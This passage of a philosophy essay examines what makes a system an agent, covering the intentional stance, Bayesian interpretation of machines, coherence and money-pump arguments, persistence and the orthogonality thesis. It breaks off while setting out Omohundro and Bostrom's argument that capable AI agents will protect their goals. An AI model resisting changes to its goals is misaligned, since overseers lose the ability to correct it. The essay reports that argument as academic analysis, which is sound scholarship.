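Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argued in 2020 that theories of this kind leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained when they replace beliefs and desires with predictions. Ordinary cases support this argument. The tenant with the faulty heater may be 95 per cent sure that this evening will be cold and still want it to be warm. If she learns that nobody can repair the heater, she should change her forecast, but she has no reason to stop wanting warmth. To describe her, we need to attribute to her one state that responds to this evidence and another that doesn't.

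Clark, who defends the predictive view, thinks it leaves room for desire. One kind of brain mechanism might produce predictions that have different roles, and those that resist revision and move the body could be what we ordinarily call desires. This seems a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory eliminates desire, but it keeps the distinction the critics wanted. Whether the brain encodes forecasts and preferences in the same way is still disputed. The equations can't settle this, because any finite set of rewards can be rewritten as a preference distribution.

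For agents that plan, active inference mostly gives desire a new name. Saying that someone gives comfort a prior probability of 0.8 adds little to saying that she finds it rewarding, unless it leads to different predictions about what she will do. One such prediction is matching, which means she would try to be comfortable 80% of the time rather than as often as possible, and this seems to be false for warmth. The relabelling is still useful because it puts goals and forecasts on the same scale, which lets an agent weigh what it wants against what it could learn.

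A fuller explanation would also cover where the preference comes from. A bacterium's preference may come from self-maintenance, but the simulated agents in the grid preferred the bottom right corner only because Torresan and colleagues chose it.

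## Agency as an interpretation of behaviour

Torresan and colleagues knew their simulated agents' preferences because they had written them. Someone watching a mouse, or a robot that a stranger built, has to infer beliefs and goals that would explain its behaviour. On one view, to be an agent is just to behave in a way that beliefs and goals can successfully explain, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it maintains itself.

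### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer meant it to, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

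Suppose we overhear a woman on the telephone asking someone to buy wine on the way home, because he is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. To predict this from physics alone, we would have to calculate a vast number of events, such as the car slowing at a junction five miles away.

Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He considers the objection that this would include the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move and invented the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance didn't help us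 predict anything new.

Dennett holds that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles and would gain nothing from the stance, which makes agency sound like a fact about the observer's ignorance. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss what different movements have in common. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of what she wants and believes groups these movements together.

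The reply is convincing about stockbrokers, but it doesn't show where agency begins. Dennett says that the strategy also works on clams and thermostats, and to some extent on lightning, and he sees no point in separating real believers from things we merely find it useful to treat as believers. Like Nagel's measure of goal-directedness, his account allows for degrees but sets no clear minimum.

Dennett does explain why a thermostat is so low on the scale. An ordinary thermostat connected to different equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature at all. Now suppose we enable it to detect people shivering, give it the information that it is in Winnipeg in December, and have it buy its own fuel. The more we add, the harder it is to find another job the device could do without internal changes. Dennett's test concerns only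 prediction, but a system that passes it in many varied situations must be complicated inside.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, that talk of goals must unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no one chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat fails the condition because the bending of a metal strip explains everything it does. *E. coli* may fail too, because a single account of its receptors and flagella covers most of its swimming towards food.

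Some philosophers apply Dennett's criterion to AI. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take the criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that their agency is real. This is a reply to critics who accept that the description is useful but insist that the systems are really just mechanisms. The reply will persuade only those who already accept the criterion, and someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance would reject it.

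### Checking what the inner states could mean

The intentional stance requires us to compare how well different descriptions predict. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a test of consistency instead. The test assumes that we know exactly how a machine works inside, and checks whether we can treat its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices without contradiction.

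A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly see the state of the world. It specifies the hidden states, the possible actions, how actions and chance change the hidden state, what the agent senses, and the reward for each action in each hidden state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

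An interpretation map ψ assigns a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states, to each internal state *m* of the machine. The machine passes if two equations hold:

```
ψ(m′) = Bayes( ψ(m), a, i )
a = best action given the belief ψ(m)
```

Here *a* is the machine's output in state *m*, *i* is the input it then receives, and *m′* is its next internal state. The top line requires the new state to stand for the belief that Bayes' theorem gives. The bottom line requires the output to be optimal for the current belief.

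For example, suppose food always arrives at the same end of a tank, either north or south. Each reading indicates the correct end with probability 0.8. Going to the correct end is worth 3 if it is north and 1 if it is south, and going to the wrong end is worth nothing. A machine starts its count at 0, adds 1 for each north reading and subtracts 1 for each south reading. It goes north if the count is 0 or more, and otherwise goes south.

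| Count | Belief that the food is north | Expected reward for north | Expected reward for south | Machine's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | South |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | North |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | North |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2.82 | 0.06 | North |

To check the beliefs, suppose the count is 1 and another north reading arrives. The probability that the food is north and the reading is correct is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The probability that the food is south and the reading is wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The new belief should be 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.94, which is what the map assigns to a count of 2. A south reading would have made the two probabilities equal, giving 0.5, which is what the map assigns to a count of 0. The beliefs match in this way at every count, because each reading multiplies or divides the odds by four. The outputs are also optimal, since the machine's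 choices don't affect the food or the readings and it only has to pick the better option each time.

Another machine can store only three counts, −1, 0 and 1, and ignores any reading that would take it outside that range. After two north readings its count is still 1, so the map gives a belief of 0.8 where Bayes' theorem gives 0.94. Under any map, a north reading that leaves the state unchanged must also leave the belief unchanged, and only complete certainty is unaffected by evidence. The machine must therefore be completely certain in state 1, and it must stay certain of the same thing when south readings take it to 0 and then −1. But a machine that is always certain of the same thing should always go to the same end, and this one sometimes goes north and sometimes south, so no map makes it a solution to this decision problem.

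The test is harsh on the three-count machine, which fails even though it usually finds the food. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that the test requires exact Bayesian updating and leaves out approximate inference, and they don't claim that all agents are rational. Any animal with a limited memory might fail for the same reason as the machine.

The test is much easier to pass if the observer may choose the decision problem. For the three-count machine, we could invent a hidden state that copies the machine's count and changes with the readings in the same way. We could then set a reward of 1 for whatever the machine does at each count and 0 for anything else. Under this interpretation, the machine is always certain of the hidden state, always right about it, and always acts optimally. We could do this for any machine whose present state and input determine its next state.

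Biehl and Virgo allow such problems because the hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not exist outside it. A machine's beliefs must be consistent but needn't be correct. If we sealed the unlimited counter in a box and fed it random clicks, it would still pass the test even though there was no food. The test can therefore apply to an agent that is badly mistaken about its surroundings, whereas the free energy principle derives a system's beliefs from its actual environment. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine together with the decision problem, so the machine alone isn't one.

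### Beliefs and goals from the outside

Because we often can't see inside a system, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use only its outward behaviour, meaning how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They study as-if agency, which is agency attributed to a system because its behaviour is consistent with having beliefs and goals, whatever is inside it. They leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more.

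One way to attribute beliefs and a goal to a system together is to describe an imaginary environment in which a success may occur at each step. The system can't observe whether it has succeeded, and its attributed goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour is optimal for that environment.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because we can always say that it believes success is impossible in its environment. Under that belief, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal. This attribution is uninformative because it fits every system. A better one would make only one behaviour optimal.

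*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that such an attribution exists for exactly those systems that behave deterministically. If a system always does the same thing after the same inputs, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour permanently rules out success. A system that chooses at random can't be the only optimal one. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans, its chance of success is the average of theirs, so always following one of the plans would do at least as well as tossing the coin.

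This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. A clock's behaviour and a chess program's can each be the single best way to pursue some goal, so being optimal for some goal isn't unique to agents.

A system's behaviour usually permits many attributions, because beliefs and goals can compensate for each other. Suppose a third machine in the tank counts without limit but goes south when the count is 0. We can account for everything it does by keeping the original rewards and saying that it started out doubtful about north, with a belief of 0.2 instead of 0.5. We can account for it equally well by saying that it started with no opinion but that food in the south is worth 2 to it and food in the north only 1.

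Even the way a system updates its beliefs depends on the attribution. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor fires a flare to the east, where there is a 0.9 probability that a ship has seen it. If there is no ship in the east, there is one in the west. She can't tell whether anyone saw the flare, and she needs only one ship to see her. Her next flare should go west, because if there is a ship in the east she has already succeeded. Two descriptions fit this behaviour. In one, she acts on the assumption that the first flare failed. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", in which the system updates on what it senses and also on not having succeeded. In the other, she updates only on what she senses, still thinks the ship is probably in the east, and places no value on a second success.

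Limits on memory complicate the result about deterministic systems. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always takes the exit, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. Without memory, his only optimal policy is to choose randomly by tossing a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds with probability 1/4. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help explain why some attributions are more natural than others.

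At present their framework doesn't rank attributions, but Dennett's reply about the lectern suggests a way to start. We can describe an environment that punishes every departure from a system's behaviour only if we already know that behaviour, so the description predicts nothing new. "It wants the food and thinks it is probably north" is much shorter and also predicts what the machine will do after readings we haven't tried. Preferring short attributions that make new predictions would exclude the most artificial ones, but it wouldn't help us choose between the two descriptions of the machine that goes south at 0.

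### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that all attributions of agency depend on choices like the observer's choice of decision problem. They take the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, treat adaptivity as a separate condition, and argue that each of the resulting four can be judged only relative to some prior choice. They call the set of these choices a reference frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

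**Individuality.** Whether a stick counts as part of the person using it to feel her way may depend on what she is doing. Similarly, we could treat a learning program's whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, and this choice may change which policy counts as optimal. But a person and a person with a stick are different systems, so it isn't surprising that they have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't depend on individuality alone.

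**Source of action.** Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in causal models, and noted that its results depend on which variables the model contains. If a model of a car includes the steering wheel but not the driver, for example, the method won't detect that anyone is choosing the turns. That omission doesn't make the driver's agency relative to the choice of model. The case for relativity is stronger where two models are equally complete, as with the diver, whose relation to the cliff edge could be treated as either a parameter or a variable.

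**Normativity.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Abel and colleagues say that the choice of principle is arbitrary, but this doesn't follow. Dennett's principle, for example, excludes the rock on the grounds that its supposed goal adds nothing to our predictions. Abel and colleagues also don't discuss the principle that Barandiaran and colleagues used, that an agent's norms come from the conditions for its own existence.

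A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. Observers can agree about the program once they specify which meaning they are using. Barandiaran and colleagues had already specified that the changes must help to maintain the system.

The argument therefore shows that nobody can test for agency without making some choices, but several of these choices only settle which system or property we are asking about.

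### Measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticise, among others, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it is optimal for that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random.

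Rajcic and Søgaard first imagine a mouse in a maze with the cheese removed. No route is now better than any other, so a mouse that is looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one that isn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is again as good as any other. Their third case is a stone, which can't move and so always does as well as any stone could. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone. These cases show that we can't always learn a goal from one situation, but we can learn more about the mouse's goal by putting it back in a maze with cheese.

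It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food, but we can always describe a finer distinction that we haven't tested. We therefore can't be certain which goal the mouse has, and there may be no fact about the finest distinctions, but a mouse that crosses the maze for every kind of cheese still differs from a stone.

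Other animals also complicate the measurement. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret its move, we need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects it to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. But a quantity can be objective even if nobody can compute it, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

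Inspecting a system's internals may not reveal its goal, because two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow, for example, may find cheese without representing it as cheese. To test whether goals can be identified from a network's raw weights, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program, called a probe, to identify each network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance.

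One paper concludes that networks' goals are not directly encoded in their weights, because a probe could not tell from the weights which of two tasks a network performed. However, the weights completely determine what a network does, so unless the two tasks have the same solution, someone could identify a network's task by running it on examples of each. The information must then be in the weights. The experiment is better evidence that goals are hard to read from raw weights than that the weights don't contain them.

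Rajcic and Søgaard argue more persuasively that any such score measures how well a formal model fits a system. They recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without trying to identify a goal inside the agent. They are also open to using existing measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

### Do organisms set their own frame?

Barandiaran and colleagues reply to the frame-dependence objection that a self-maintaining system draws its own boundary, which they meant their regress argument to show. Such a system also seems to set its own norms, since a bacterium falls apart without food whatever frame anyone chooses.

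*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test this reply, because its definition of regulation covers systems that regulate themselves. The observer first picks a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees, or the conditions in which an organism can live. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial.

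They say that the observer chooses the good set, and that different observers might choose different ones. Nothing in the definition prevents a perverse choice. For example, once a bacterium has dissolved and its molecules have drifted apart, it stays that way, so an observer who called those states good would have to count it as an excellent regulator.

Self-maintenance gives us a reason to reject some choices of goal. Suppose a researcher has engineered a bacterium to glow and treats glowing as its goal, while a colleague thinks its goal is to keep its metabolism going. If the glow fails, the bacterium carries on feeding and repairing its membrane, but if the metabolism fails, the feeding, the repair and the glow all stop. Both researchers can discover that the bacterium's processes depend on one another in this way, whichever goal they prefer, and no similar fact about the bacterium supports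 treating glowing or dissolving as its goal.

However, this fact still leaves the observer some choices about the frame. The period we consider affects which processes count as depending on others, because a membrane would last for a second without the enzymes that help to renew it, but not for a week. When a bacterium divides, we have to decide whether it has ended or continued as two before we can say whether dividing was a success by its own standard. Barandiaran and colleagues couldn't say whether a beaver's dam belongs to the beaver. Even so, self-maintaining systems limit the reasonable frames much more than thermostats do.

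### Relative or arbitrary

Velocity depends on the frame of reference but isn't arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both statements are true, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Some quantities, such as the difference in velocity between two passengers walking along the train, are the same in both frames.

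We don't yet have clear rules for relating different interpretations of a system's agency. Abel and colleagues don't define a frame exactly, so they have no rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another. McGregor and colleagues point out that in standard decision theory, different representations of someone's preferences are related by fairly simple transformations, like the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In their own framework, however, the environments that fit a single behaviour can be completely unlike each other.

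A property can be objective without such a rule, though. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on the species and the dose. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can kill a dog. No general formula converts one fact into the other, but neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we fix the decision problem in the tank, the three-count machine fails, and no observer can make it pass by choosing a different map.

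Almost anything counts as an agent in a frame designed to make it one, but some descriptions hold across many reasonable frames. A bacterium counts as self-maintaining across many reasonable choices of period and boundary, while a lectern counts as an agent only if we choose its beliefs and desires to match what it would do anyway. We similarly call arsenic a poison and water harmless, even though almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose, because arsenic kills at doses people might actually take.

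## Does agency require a specific goal?

A bacterium that runs out of sugar fails by its own standard, and an observer can always find some goal that fits what it does, but neither fact shows that it aims at anything in particular. However, decision theorists usually represent an agent by a utility function that covers every outcome, and some writers on AI have argued that any sufficiently capable agent must behave as if it had such a function.

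The strong version of this idea is that a system is an agent only if it has a specific goal, one that singles out definite outcomes or ranks them all, allowing ties. A weaker claim is that an agent needs only some norm, a standard it can fail to meet. A hiker who has to be home before dark has a norm, which rules out the longest walks but leaves open which of the others to take. If she also wants the walk with the best view, she has a specific goal that ranks them. Anyone with a specific goal also has a norm, since they can fail to achieve the goal, but the hiker who only has to be home before dark has a norm without a specific goal.

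### The coherence argument

According to the coherence argument, an agent without a consistent ranking will throw away things it values. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version about future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. It has three premises:

- **Exploitability:** if an agent violates any of four axioms of rational preference, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose.
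- **Avoidance:** highly capable systems will not be open to such losses, because their makers will put a lot of work into making them competent.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy these four axioms. In the table, A, B and C can each be a guaranteed outcome or a gamble.

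| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of C into both doesn't change this |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse |

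The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates exploitation with a dean who has three contracts for a new professor in 1955: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each gives him more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers assistant to full, because the pay difference is large. He starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant one. He then pays $20 to move to the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full one. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

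If the professor knows about all three offers in advance, he can avoid this. He can see that if he accepted the associate professorship, he would then pay to give it up and end up back at the full professorship, $60 poorer. So he stops at the assistant professorship, having paid $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one.

Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. With the same contracts, the dean might begin by offering to end the negotiations for $20 and let the professor stay a full professor. If the professor refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship for free, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer, he would choose assistant over full. At the offer before that, he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would choose associate. So if he refuses to pay now, he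 will end up as an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 and stay a full one. He pays, although he could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing every offer.

The money pump argument is a good one against circular preferences, but Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate Continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of a bad outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk or any smaller one. This may be extravagant, but each payment does reduce the agent's risk, so the agent isn't certain to lose.

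The claim about goals depends mainly on Transitivity, which keeps a ranking free of cycles, and Completeness, which makes it cover every outcome. Continuity matters less. Someone who always puts safety first, and considers comfort only when two options are equally safe, violates Continuity but can still rank every outcome.

### The twitching creature

Even an agent that satisfied all four axioms might not have a goal in any useful sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes and then replies to an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Imagine a creature that just twitches on the ground. As with the three-count machine in the tank, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. The creature maximises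 this function. We could do the same for any behaviour, so learning that a creature maximises some utility function doesn't tell us what it will do.

This undermines the premise of informativeness. Shah accepts that people may well build AI systems with goals, but thinks the reasons are facts about the builders, not the axioms. Bales similarly suggests that it may sometimes be more useful to ask what sort of goals, if any, an AI system will develop than to look for a formal model of how it decides.

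The money pump may not exclude such inventions. The professor's behaviour looks wasteful, but he may have enjoyed the haggling. Someone who pays to travel to Paris and pays again to come home also ends up where she started with less money, as Grace points out, and nobody thinks the airline has exploited her.

To solve this, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. If it is irrational to care about having missed the chance to keep a contract for free, the professor can't use that difference to excuse his choices. This makes the money pump work again, but it relies on a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, which the four axioms don't supply. Nor can we avoid the problem by considering only where someone ends up, because a person who wants to walk the whole length of a river cares about how she reaches the sea.

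### Pressure towards coherence

Grace replies that Shah's objection is only about how behaviour looks from outside, whereas coherence depends on the preferences a creature actually has. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the quarrelling couple will probably drive off once they agree. A twitching creature might likewise have conflicting urges, and if it can notice and resolve the conflict, its behaviour will change.

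In a more realistic example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits her to evenings. She now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the program is really trying to get her a good membership and save her money, but weighs these aims differently each time, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, even though we could invent a preference for exactly this sequence of purchases.

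Grace concludes that coherence makes some kinds of behaviour more likely but rules none out. A creature that stops working against itself will usually get better at bringing about whatever it already favoured, so it will look more goal-directed, but it is unlikely to start favouring one exact series of twitches.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that such pressure can change a creature from within only if the creature can detect the inconsistency, can alter its own preferences, stands to lose enough for it to matter, and treats that likely loss as a reason to change. A bacterium probably can't do any of this, although natural selection might remove wasteful bacteria. Grace, the paper's author, admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument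 also applies only to creatures that already have something like preferences, so it may help to predict how agents develop, but it can't show that a system needs a ranking to be an agent.

In a comment on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real creature to maximise expected utility. Grace's argument requires preferences that are distinct from behaviour, but when she considers what would count as a preference, she appeals to a tendency to favour certain outcomes in many circumstances, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Real people can also be more or less healthy, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn very little about livers.

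This objection is weaker for artificial agents whose preferences a designer wrote down. In Torresan and colleagues' simulations, we can find the preference in the program, change it and watch the agent go to a different square. A similar test might work for animals if we could alter an animal's brain in a way that changed which outcomes it pursued but not what it believed. However, nobody has identified anything in a bacterium or a person that assigns a number to every possible outcome. For now, expected utility is part of our models of them, and we don't know whether anything inside them corresponds to it.

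### Options that an agent can't compare

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that Completeness is the weak point in the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. Thornley reviews the theorems that writers on AI had cited and finds that none proves this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't mention losses. Others concern only an agent's beliefs, or assume Completeness from the start. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

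Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, she will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. If she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not help her decide. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates Completeness, even though she will still choose something if she has to.

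One of Grace's examples has a gap of this kind. She imagines a creature that is indifferent about trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, and expects it to settle on an exact rate, such as 12. Suppose it trades 14 blue balls for a red one, then trades the red one for 11 blue balls. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up with three fewer blue balls.

An exact exchange rate between red and blue balls would prevent this loss, but so would Thornley's proposed rule of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. After giving up 14 blue balls for the red one, the creature would refuse to trade the red one for 11 blue balls. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer 11 blue balls to the red one. Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent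 has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices.

Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the assumption that only the options still available should affect a choice. The 14 blue balls the creature once had would then be irrelevant, and it would have no reason to refuse 11. But a creature could follow Thornley's rule even if the rule is irrational, and a definition of agency has to cover irrational agents too.

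Bales suspects that the money pump for Completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. But no single exchange rate between blue and red balls fits the creature's behaviour. After giving up 14 blue balls for the red one, it will refuse to trade the red ball back for 12, but after giving up 11, it may accept 12. A utility function over whole histories could still fit these choices, but one could also fit the twitching creature's.

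### Norms that leave the goal open

Definitions based on self-maintenance don't require a specific goal either. Suppose a system can survive only while it holds between 2 and 8 units of a nutrient. This range is its viability region, and staying within it is the system's norm. One such system might keep its level near 5, another might hold it at 6.5, and a third might let it fall to 3 and then feed until it reaches 7. All three meet the norm, which rules out starving and overfeeding but doesn't set a target within the range.

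Someone who thinks agents need a ranking could reply that this norm is a ranking, in which all levels from 2 to 8 are equally good and all others equally bad. That would satisfy Completeness, but the ranking is too coarse for us to predict from it whether the system will settle at 3 or 7. It also assumes that the levels from 2 to 8 are equally good, when we know only that the system can survive at each of them.

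Risk can make the norm more specific. If disturbances can add or remove up to 1 unit before the system can respond, any target from 3 to 7 is perfectly safe. If they can change the level by up to 3 units, only a target of 5 is perfectly safe. The norm may therefore narrow to one nutrient level when the surroundings are dangerous, but it still leaves other choices open, such as which of two equally rich and safe patches to feed in.

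An agent's norms may also conflict, if its habits, and not only its metabolism, can set norms. A smoker's habit lasts only if she keeps smoking, but her lungs would do better if she stopped. These two norms don't determine how to weigh damage to her lungs against damage to the habit, so they leave some options unranked, which Completeness rules out.

Active inference comes closer to requiring a specific goal, because a prior preference ranks all outcomes by giving each a probability. But a broad preference doesn't specify a single target. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.19 to each of levels 3 to 7 and divides the remaining 0.05 among the other levels. An agent that maximises expected log-preference has no reason to favour one of these five levels over another, and an agent that matches the distribution of its outcomes to the preference will visit all five.

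The ranking also comes from the choice of mathematics, not from evidence about agents. A single probability distribution can't represent a preferential gap, because if two outcomes are equally probable, any slight increase in the probability of one breaks the tie. Friston and colleagues require a particular end state for intentional behaviour but not for sentient behaviour.

### Is persistence the goal?

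Persistence is a less specific goal than it sounds, though perhaps every self-maintaining agent has it and keeps its nutrient between 2 and 8 only as a means to it. Some bacteria survive a famine by swimming in search of food, and others by turning into dormant spores. Nothing in the 2009 definition makes a longer life a greater success, so the goal of persisting doesn't rank outcomes by how long the agent survives. If the goal were instead to last for ever, the agent would be bound to fail.

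Agents also sometimes do things that destroy them. When a honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually stays in the skin and tears out of the bee's body, killing the bee. In a human embryo, cells between the developing fingers dismantle themselves, which separates the fingers. Some people knowingly give their lives to save others.

A common reply is that these acts help a larger system to persist. A bee colony is a good candidate for a self-maintaining system because it replaces its workers, stores food and regulates the temperature of its nest. The reply is even stronger for the embryo, whose body supplies each cell with almost everything it needs. But if an act has to help maintain the agent that performs it, then, oddly, the bee is an agent when it feeds itself but not when it stings, although both acts depend on the same nervous system.

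Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, before it can multiply and spread to their neighbours. The neighbours are often close relatives, so natural selection can explain this behaviour. But related cells scattered through a pond don't necessarily sustain one another's processes, so there may be no larger agent for the death to preserve.

Human self-sacrifice raises the same problem. If a woman drowns while trying to save a stranger's child, we could say she was preserving her community, humanity or her idea of who she was. We can always find a larger system that she was preserving if we choose it after seeing what she did, just as we can always find a utility function for the twitching creature. In a fair test, we would first identify a network of mutually dependent processes, and then ask whether the act helped to maintain it. The bee's colony would probably pass this test,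 but humanity would not, because it would have continued whether or not the child drowned.

A better answer is that an agent must maintain itself to have any norms, but not everything it does has to aim at persistence. People acquire other norms, such as loyalty to a friend, and these can outweigh survival. On this view, the bee's fatal sting and a bacterium's swim into poison are exceptions to activity that generally maintains the agent. Persistence is then a condition for having goals, but the agent's more specific goals must have another source.

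### The orthogonality thesis

A built-in norm of persistence seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. According to the thesis, how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A highly intelligent system's only final goal might be to count grains of sand, or to switch itself off. If every agent must have a norm of persistence, it is hard to see how an agent could have switching itself off as its only goal.

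Much of this conflict comes from two uses of the word "agent". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a machine could be an intelligent agent even if people built it, maintained it and chose its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would not call that machine an agent, so its goals are not a counterexample to their definition. Their definition also allows a self-maintaining agent to have goals besides maintaining itself. For example, a person needs food and air to survive, but she might spend her life counting grains of sand, or sacrifice it for someone else.

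If only self-maintaining systems could be intelligent, and persistence were a final goal for all of them, then every intelligent system would share a final goal, contrary to the thesis. But language models can solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming, and they don't maintain themselves. One could deny that this is real intelligence, but it involves the kinds of skill that Bostrom had in mind.

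Many final goals give a system a reason to survive for a while, because it can't pursue them if it no longer exists. Unlike a norm of persistence, this reason depends on the goal. A machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand in one bucket would have no further reason to survive once it had finished.

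## Does agency require a stable goal?

A goal can be specific without being stable. A stable goal stays the same over time, even while the agent itself changes. On Monday, someone might want above all to finish a novel, then lose interest in it on Tuesday and want to learn the cello instead. Some writers on AI argue that capable agents will have stable goals because they will protect whatever goals they start with. If so, stability might follow from agency even though no minimal definition mentions it.

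### Why an agent might protect its goals

The argument comes mainly from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. We can set it out as four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
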